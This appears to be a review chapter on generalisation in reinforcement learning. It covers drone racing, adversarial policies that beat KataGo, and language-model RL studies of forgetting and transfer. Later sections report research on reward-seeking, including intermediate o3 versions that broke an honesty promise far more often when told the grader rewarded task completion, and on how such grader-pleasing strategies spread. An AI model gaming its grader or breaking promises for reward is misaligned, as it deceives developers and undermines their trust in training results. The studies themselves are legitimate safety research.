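Memory seems to have helped the cube policy adapt. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time per flip later levelled off at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, then the policy sped up again. A separate small network also predicted from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

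### One drone policy for many racetracks

A drone policy trained on a single racetrack usually crashes on any other, often before completing a lap. Green and colleagues wanted one policy that could fly a new track on its first attempt, so they varied the task instead of the physics.

The position and direction of the gates that the drone must fly through varied during training. A generator drew a smooth closed curve in space and placed gates along it, so that every track had at least one flyable route. The researchers trained the policy with PPO in 96 simulated environments at once, and the program replaced a track when the policy's return on it stopped changing. Training took 500 million steps, or about two hours on one graphics processor. When the researchers placed gates at random instead of along a curve, the policy's score on new tracks fell by half.

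In simulation, the policy completed at least one lap without crashing in 69.8% of runs on 40 unseen tracks, 31 from the same generator and nine designed by people. The best earlier method did so in 2.4% of runs, and policies trained on a single track did so in none. A version that received camera images and partial information about the drone's motion reached 60.8%, also in simulation.

The researchers then flew the policy on a real drone around four of the tracks designed by people. It completed all four without any tuning for the track. These are the lap times in seconds:

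| Track | Specialist, simulated | General policy, simulated | General policy, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 3.27 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 5.28 |

Each specialist had trained on that track alone. The general policy's laps took between 9% and 37% longer than the specialists', and its speed was 14.5% lower on average. Green and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict trade-off between speed and generalisation. With further training on one track, the general policy became at least as fast as the specialist, in about a quarter of the iterations a specialist needs from scratch.

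Two small tests suggest that specialists fail because they memorise one sequence of observations and actions. In the first, the researchers added a gate to the Figure8 track, directly on the route the specialist already flew. The specialist passed through the gate and then crashed, although it did not need to change course. In the second, the BigS specialist flew the Kidney track and turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its own track had required. Training on the four tracks one after another did not help, because success on each track fell to zero as soon as training moved on, much as in the parking simulations.

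A version of the drone's policy with memory scored 13% lower on new tracks, probably because the policy already received everything it needed, including the positions of the next two gates. The robot hand, by contrast, had to infer its cube's size and weight.

The hardware result has limited generality. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position, and the policy ran on a separate computer. The policy had also completed all four tracks in simulation. Even if the tracks had been a random sample, a policy that succeeds on 70% of tracks would complete all four about 24% of the time. Most of the simulated test tracks came from the generator used for training, and the researchers have not tested moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.

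### What hardware trials can establish

One successful flight proves that a policy can transfer to a real drone, which simulation alone cannot do, but it is weak evidence of how often transfer works. Suppose 20 laboratories each try a method that works one time in ten. About two will succeed, and if only the successful ones publish, every published trial will be a success. Researchers can also bias the results through their choice of robot, track and test day.

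Longer trials help with part of this problem. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a vision-based policy flew 75 laps on three small real tracks without a crash. If the laps were independent, a crash rate above about 4% per lap would be unlikely. But the laps came from only 15 flights, so they may not be independent, and they don't show how the policy would perform on other tracks.

Controlled comparisons on hardware are rarer and more informative. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared two ways of training racing drones, using the same simulator, randomisation and hardware for both. Neither method's drones crashed in simulation. On real tracks, the drones trained by racing against opponents crashed substantially less often than the others. As with the robot hand, the simulation results did not show which policy would transfer better.

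Without such controls, we can't easily tell whether randomisation was necessary. *Crazyflow* (2026) reports real flights by a policy trained without randomised physics. The researchers tested it on a different drone, with a low battery, without one propeller guard, and with an extra 11 grams, about a quarter of the drone's weight. They conclude that the policy was not brittle. A conventional controller also became much less accurate under these changes, which suggests that they made the task harder. An accurate simulator may therefore sometimes be enough, but the study did not include a matching policy trained with randomised physics, so it can't show what randomisation would have added.

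### Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. A single neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the positions that could follow the most promising moves.

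KataGo's official networks begin to play nonsensically on boards much larger than usual, with 30 or more lines to a side, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. A volunteer trained a copy on large boards for months, and that copy now beats the official networks on such boards almost every time.

More surprisingly, Go programs can also fail on the ordinary board under the ordinary rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games against a version much stronger than any person, after training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and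 often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the whole group.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move. A search that large takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the recorded games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. In normal play, KataGo is stronger than human players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

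Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, but it had never trained against either. People using the same strategy have beaten both, along with several other programs.

The drone trials may make success look too common, while these games make failure look too common because the attacker searched for failures. The attacker's 97% win rate is therefore not an estimate of how often KataGo blunders against ordinary opponents. The games still show that a program can be far better than people on average and fail in positions that amateurs handle.

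### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the program by starting some of its practice games, at first 0.08% of them, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the old design caused the problem. After each repair, the researchers trained new attackers:

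| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of ring, with differences such as its size and the stones inside it that matter little to a human defender. Another attacker found an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched only 512 positions.

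The repairs did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Still, that attacker needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the program.

The program learned to resist the attacks it was trained on but not close variants of them, which resembles the generalisation gap between training levels and new ones. The transformer also lost, so the old network design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose.

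They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might close the gap, as thousands of levels did in CoinRun. The obstacle is the computation needed to find new attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times the amount needed to learn to resist them. Other possibilities include training against a varied population of opponents and letting the program keep learning while under attack.

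## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

KataGo, the robot hand and the racing drone started with random weights. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge because it has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics, programming or use of tools. These models still overfit, forget and need a lot of experience, though in different ways.

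### How the training differs

The language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The reward often comes only at the end, from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

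Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the checker scores them. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Useful prompts, like the levels that PLR selects, are therefore neither mastered nor impossible. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, removed science questions that another model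 got entirely right or entirely wrong in eight attempts.

GRPO trains no value network, so it avoids the diverging value estimates that ruined some SAC agents. It also learns from answers written by the current model or a very recent version of it.

Pre-training makes it harder to tell whether a context is unseen. In CoinRun, researchers knew exactly which levels their agents had played, but a language model's pre-training data may include a test question or one very like it.

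### Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a simulated robot task and, with a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. When supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill, those scores fell substantially, and they fell most when the new task was mathematics.

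In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more training.

Both groups credit on-policy data, and a small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues helps show why. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so an even digit has five correct answers. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network initially outputs "4" 45% of the time, "8" 10%, "2" 5% and an odd digit 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer the network already gives. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the proportions of the rest, the network will output "4" 75% of the time, "8" 17% and "2" 8%. A supervised dataset might instead label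 every such image "2". Both networks would always be right, but the KL divergence from the original policy would be 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 3.00 after supervised training.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the original in this sense. They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on old ones. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. KL divergence is not symmetric, and these figures use the version that averages over the original policy's answers. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even when weighted by the importance estimates that elastic weight consolidation uses.

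In the digit experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm. On the science questions, they tested whether learning from mistakes explained the difference in forgetting between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

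Many reinforcement-learning methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this does not seem to explain why they cause less forgetting. Shenfeld's models had no such penalty, and removing it made little difference in most of the tests in *Retaining by Doing*. The model also did not need to write fresh answers at every step. Supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, although using answers from the original model alone was not enough.

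### Forgetting over five tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests made forgetting look milder than it is. One study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, which may have seen them in pre-training, and another relied on a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues chose five datasets from 2025 that the model found unfamiliar: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on each in turn. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent:

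| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −14.1 |
| CPO, Luo's method | 69.7 | 67.3 | −2.4 |

These averages include the last task, which no later training could damage. On the four earlier tasks alone, the average loss was about 28 points for supervised fine-tuning and 14 for GRPO. In navigation, the model trained with GRPO ended at 15%, below the 21% it had scored before any of this training.

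Luo's models did forget when trained by reinforcement learning, but only about half as much as with supervised fine-tuning. These results contradict the view that reinforcement learning causes almost no forgetting, but they agree with the finding that it causes less than supervised fine-tuning. The number of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since the two earlier studies trained each model on one new task, while Luo's models had to retain skills through as many as four more rounds.

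The groups also disagree about where to measure KL divergence. Luo and colleagues argue that what matters is how much the model's behaviour has changed on the old task, and they prove that

$$\text{loss} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H \cdot \text{KL}}{2}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards on the old task, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average divergence per token. To measure it, one gives the old model prompts from the old task, lets it write answers, and compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each point. With $B = 1$, $H = 100$ and an average KL of 0.0002, the expected reward can fall by at most 0.1.

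The bound weakens as answers get longer. With 1,000 tokens and the same KL, it allows a loss of 0.32. A model can also diverge a lot without forgetting anything, for example if it learns to phrase correct answers differently.

A model can change little on a new task and a lot on an old one, so divergence on the new task is a reliable guide to change on the old one only when the two tasks are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues chose to measure divergence on the new task because nobody can list, let alone test, everything a large model could do before. Their measure is easier to use than Luo's but lacks its guarantee.

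Luo and colleagues conclude that penalising divergence on the current task does not reliably prevent forgetting. In the table, GRPO's final score was 3.7 points higher with the penalty, but they found no consistent gain across three model sizes. Their method, CPO, identifies the weights that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. It resembles elastic weight consolidation but needs no extra gradient calculations to decide which weights matter. When they protected randomly chosen weights instead, the final score was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. CPO learned new tasks almost as well as GSPO, which suggests that protecting old skills reduced plasticity only slightly over these five tasks.

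On 11 tests of vision and reasoning outside the five tasks, the model's average score also fell, from 59.5% before training to 53.1% with GRPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. With CPO, it rose to 64.3%.

### What carries over from mathematics and code

Developers train language models on mathematics and code partly because a program can check the answers, and they hope the improvement will spread to other tasks. Zeng and colleagues review evidence that it does. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, became very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because the model also had other training. In a more informative comparison, Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in a wide range of other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics had limited benefits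 elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues also tried training only on open-ended prompts, such as requests for writing or advice, and used a second language model to score the answers. Their model rarely learned to reason step by step. It tended to write longer answers instead, because scoring models often rate these more highly. Zeng and colleagues therefore mixed open-ended prompts with mathematics and science questions, and penalised answers that grew longer without more reasoning. The combined training improved performance on both kinds of task.

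Whether training helps with a new task may depend more on shared abilities than on shared appearance. *TRON* (2026) describes 520 programs that generate visual reasoning problems whose answers can be checked exactly. Training on one group of problems helped more with tasks that needed the same ability than with tasks that had the same visual format. This is more encouraging than the result for the Atari agents, which failed when a paddle changed colour. The paper recommends training on the widest possible range of problems, because developers cannot tell in advance which abilities a future task will need.

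### New abilities or better use of old ones

Better scores after training do not show that a model has learned to do anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

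$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when they had many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. One weakness of this test is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct final answer by luck or through faulty reasoning.

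It is hard to tell whether a commercial language model learned a strategy through reinforcement learning, because nobody knows everything it learned in pre-training. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial system in which the model transforms strings of symbols according to rules, so they knew exactly what its pre-training contained. They conclude that reinforcement learning can combine basic skills into higher-level strategies. Their experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but it cannot show how often it happens in large models.

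*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues for an intermediate explanation, that reinforcement learning improves a model's judgement about when to trust or revise an answer more than its skill at producing answers. Suppose a model's drafts are right 60% of the time. If it learns to recognise every wrong draft and tries again once, with the same chance of success, its accuracy rises to 84% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) even though its drafts are no better. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

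On-policy training is also limited because it can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one about 0.16% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Training only on its own answers keeps a model close to its old behaviour, which reduces forgetting, but also makes it slow to discover anything far from that behaviour.

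### The same questions under two labels

Training can also make a model worse at questions it is able to answer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model in which this happens. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of easy multiple-choice science questions, using the same questions with both labels.

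They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, with a reward for correct answers:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
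|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Labelled B | 0.40 | 0 |

The model now responded as Alice almost every time. Training on B questions instead made it respond mostly as Bob, and its accuracy on A questions fell sharply.

A simplified model explains the result. Let policy $i$ have weight $w_i$ in the mixture and average reward $r_i$ on the training tasks, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If training changes only the weights, each one depends on an underlying score $\eta_i$ that changes at the rate

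$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

On A questions, Alice earns more reward than average and Bob earns none, so Alice's share grows until Bob disappears. The equation does not include how either character behaves on B questions. When two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. As with goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, training on tasks where two policies do equally well does not favour the one that developers would prefer on other tasks.

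Barzdukas and colleagues interpret the drop to zero as a change in which behaviour the model selects, although it resembles catastrophic forgetting. The trained model answered questions labelled A about as accurately as the original Gemma model, which had scored 0.65, so it had evidently kept the knowledge needed for the identical questions labelled B. A falling score alone therefore can't show whether a model has lost a skill or stopped using it.

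The same pattern appeared in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names. In another version, the questions were dated. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on that year's tasks, but the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027.

The researchers planted these behaviours and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. Their experiment shows that a model can succeed in training and still fail completely on the same questions elsewhere, but not how common this is. As in the Procgen tests, the size of the gain also depended on how they chose the model's output. The figures above come from always taking the most probable token. In preliminary tests with sampled tokens, accuracy on A questions rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

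### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also learn to predict what its grader, the program or model that scores it, will reward, and act on that prediction. This is called *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because the grader would probably notice.

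When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test and respond to what the tester seemed to want.

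Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
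| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. Before reading any documents, it had already broken the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. In 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about coding style over those of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training, which suggests that they had not simply become more responsive to any instructions in the documents.

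These results come from intermediate versions of one model, not from the publicly released o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt was a course project, but the result suggests that the effect depends on the model, or on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

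More varied training may not remove reward-seeking. Placing coins randomly weakened the CoinRun agents' habit of running right because that habit stopped earning the reward. But a model that correctly predicts its grader earns the reward in every task, so varying the tasks does not weaken its strategy.

### How strategies spread

Varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a trait of a model's answers can spread although the reward never mentions it. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changes, the equation reduces to

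$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r}$$

where $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, $\bar z$ is the share of answers that have it, and $r$ is the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers discuss what the grader will check, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The covariance is 0.025 and the average reward 0.55, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 54.5%. After ten such rounds, it would be 86%.

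The researchers tested the idea on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They never rewarded the trait directly, but it became more common when it correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative.

The number of different tasks changes how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 updates. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 updates of practice, and with 100 kinds it gets about 10. A strategy that works on every kind benefits from all 1,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reports this effect in a toy model. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking became dominant even when it started out very rare. The relationship between its initial rarity and the variety needed was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

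*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for measuring what makes traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These include desirable strategies, such as checking an answer before submitting it, but also reward-seeking. Variety makes level-specific tricks ineffective, as it did in CoinRun, but it does not favour general skills over general ways of pleasing the grader.

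### The cost of experience

Language models still need many samples to learn by reinforcement. Zeng and colleagues trained for up to about 700 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 128 prompts per step, or about 1.4 million answers in total. If an answer averages 2,000 tokens and each token counts as an action, that is nearly 3 billion actions, more than ten times as many as a CoinRun agent took. The answers covered at most 90,000 prompts from a pool of 340,000, so the model had little chance to memorise individual questions.

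Collecting experience takes longer and costs more when the agent has to use tools. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents to answer research questions by searching the web, which can take hundreds of searches per attempt. They built a local collection of documents to replace the live web, which cut the time spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8, and the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained with the local collection did as well on the live web as agents trained there, in all three fields tested.

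Robots trained in simulation rarely transfer this well to the real world, but a local search engine can return real web pages. The saving also lowers the price of experience but not the amount the agent needs.

### Unfamiliar games

Language models have recently become good at the kind of test on which earlier deep reinforcement-learning agents did worst. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

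By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Failure on unfamiliar games is therefore no longer common to all AI systems trained with reinforcement learning.

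Both models already knew about keys, doors and obstacles from pre-training, and they can reason about a new game before each move, so their scores are not evidence that agents trained from scratch generalize well. The scores also do not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and pre-training, and the 30-point difference between Astra's two results shows that the test setup matters too. Nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 results suggests that an agent like double DQN, which learned new grid games far more slowly than people or reasoning models did, would learn any faster.
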